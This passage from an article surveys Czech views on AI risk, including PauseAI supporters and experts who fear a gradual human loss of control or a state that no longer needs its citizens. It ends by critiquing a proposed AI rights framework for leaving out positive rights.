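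Czech groups have also taken up these questions. Besides the effective altruism association and Responsible AI in Prague, they include active supporters of PauseAI, an international movement campaigning to pause development of the most powerful systems, according to a photo caption in Ferčíková Konečná's article. The caption adds that Czech politicians, with some exceptions, pay little attention to the threat.

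### Losing control slowly

Several Czech experts worry less about a sudden AI takeover than about people gradually losing influence. Michal Pěchouček founded the Prague AI center where Bajgar now has an affiliation and is the new rector of the Czech Technical University. The university reported in May that he does not fear AI will take over the world, and that he sees the biggest danger in people gradually losing the ability to make decisions (CTU, 2026). Jan Romportl, an AI expert who spoke at a conference in Ostrava, warns in Impuls' *Pokud vznikne psychopatická AI, jsme v loji všichni. Ale ještě máme šanci* (2026) that AI could gradually deprive humanity of control over its own fate, even though it may help to cure diseases.

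Kulveit raised a similar concern about democracy in the October programme, warning that AI could leave states with no need for their citizens. Governments now depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives citizens some power over them. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to them.

The rights proposal is weakest against this kind of danger, because a government could neglect citizens it no longer needed without any AI system killing, injuring or robbing them. The protections these citizens would want most, such as an income or health care, are positive rights, which Bajgar and Hořeňovský deliberately left out.
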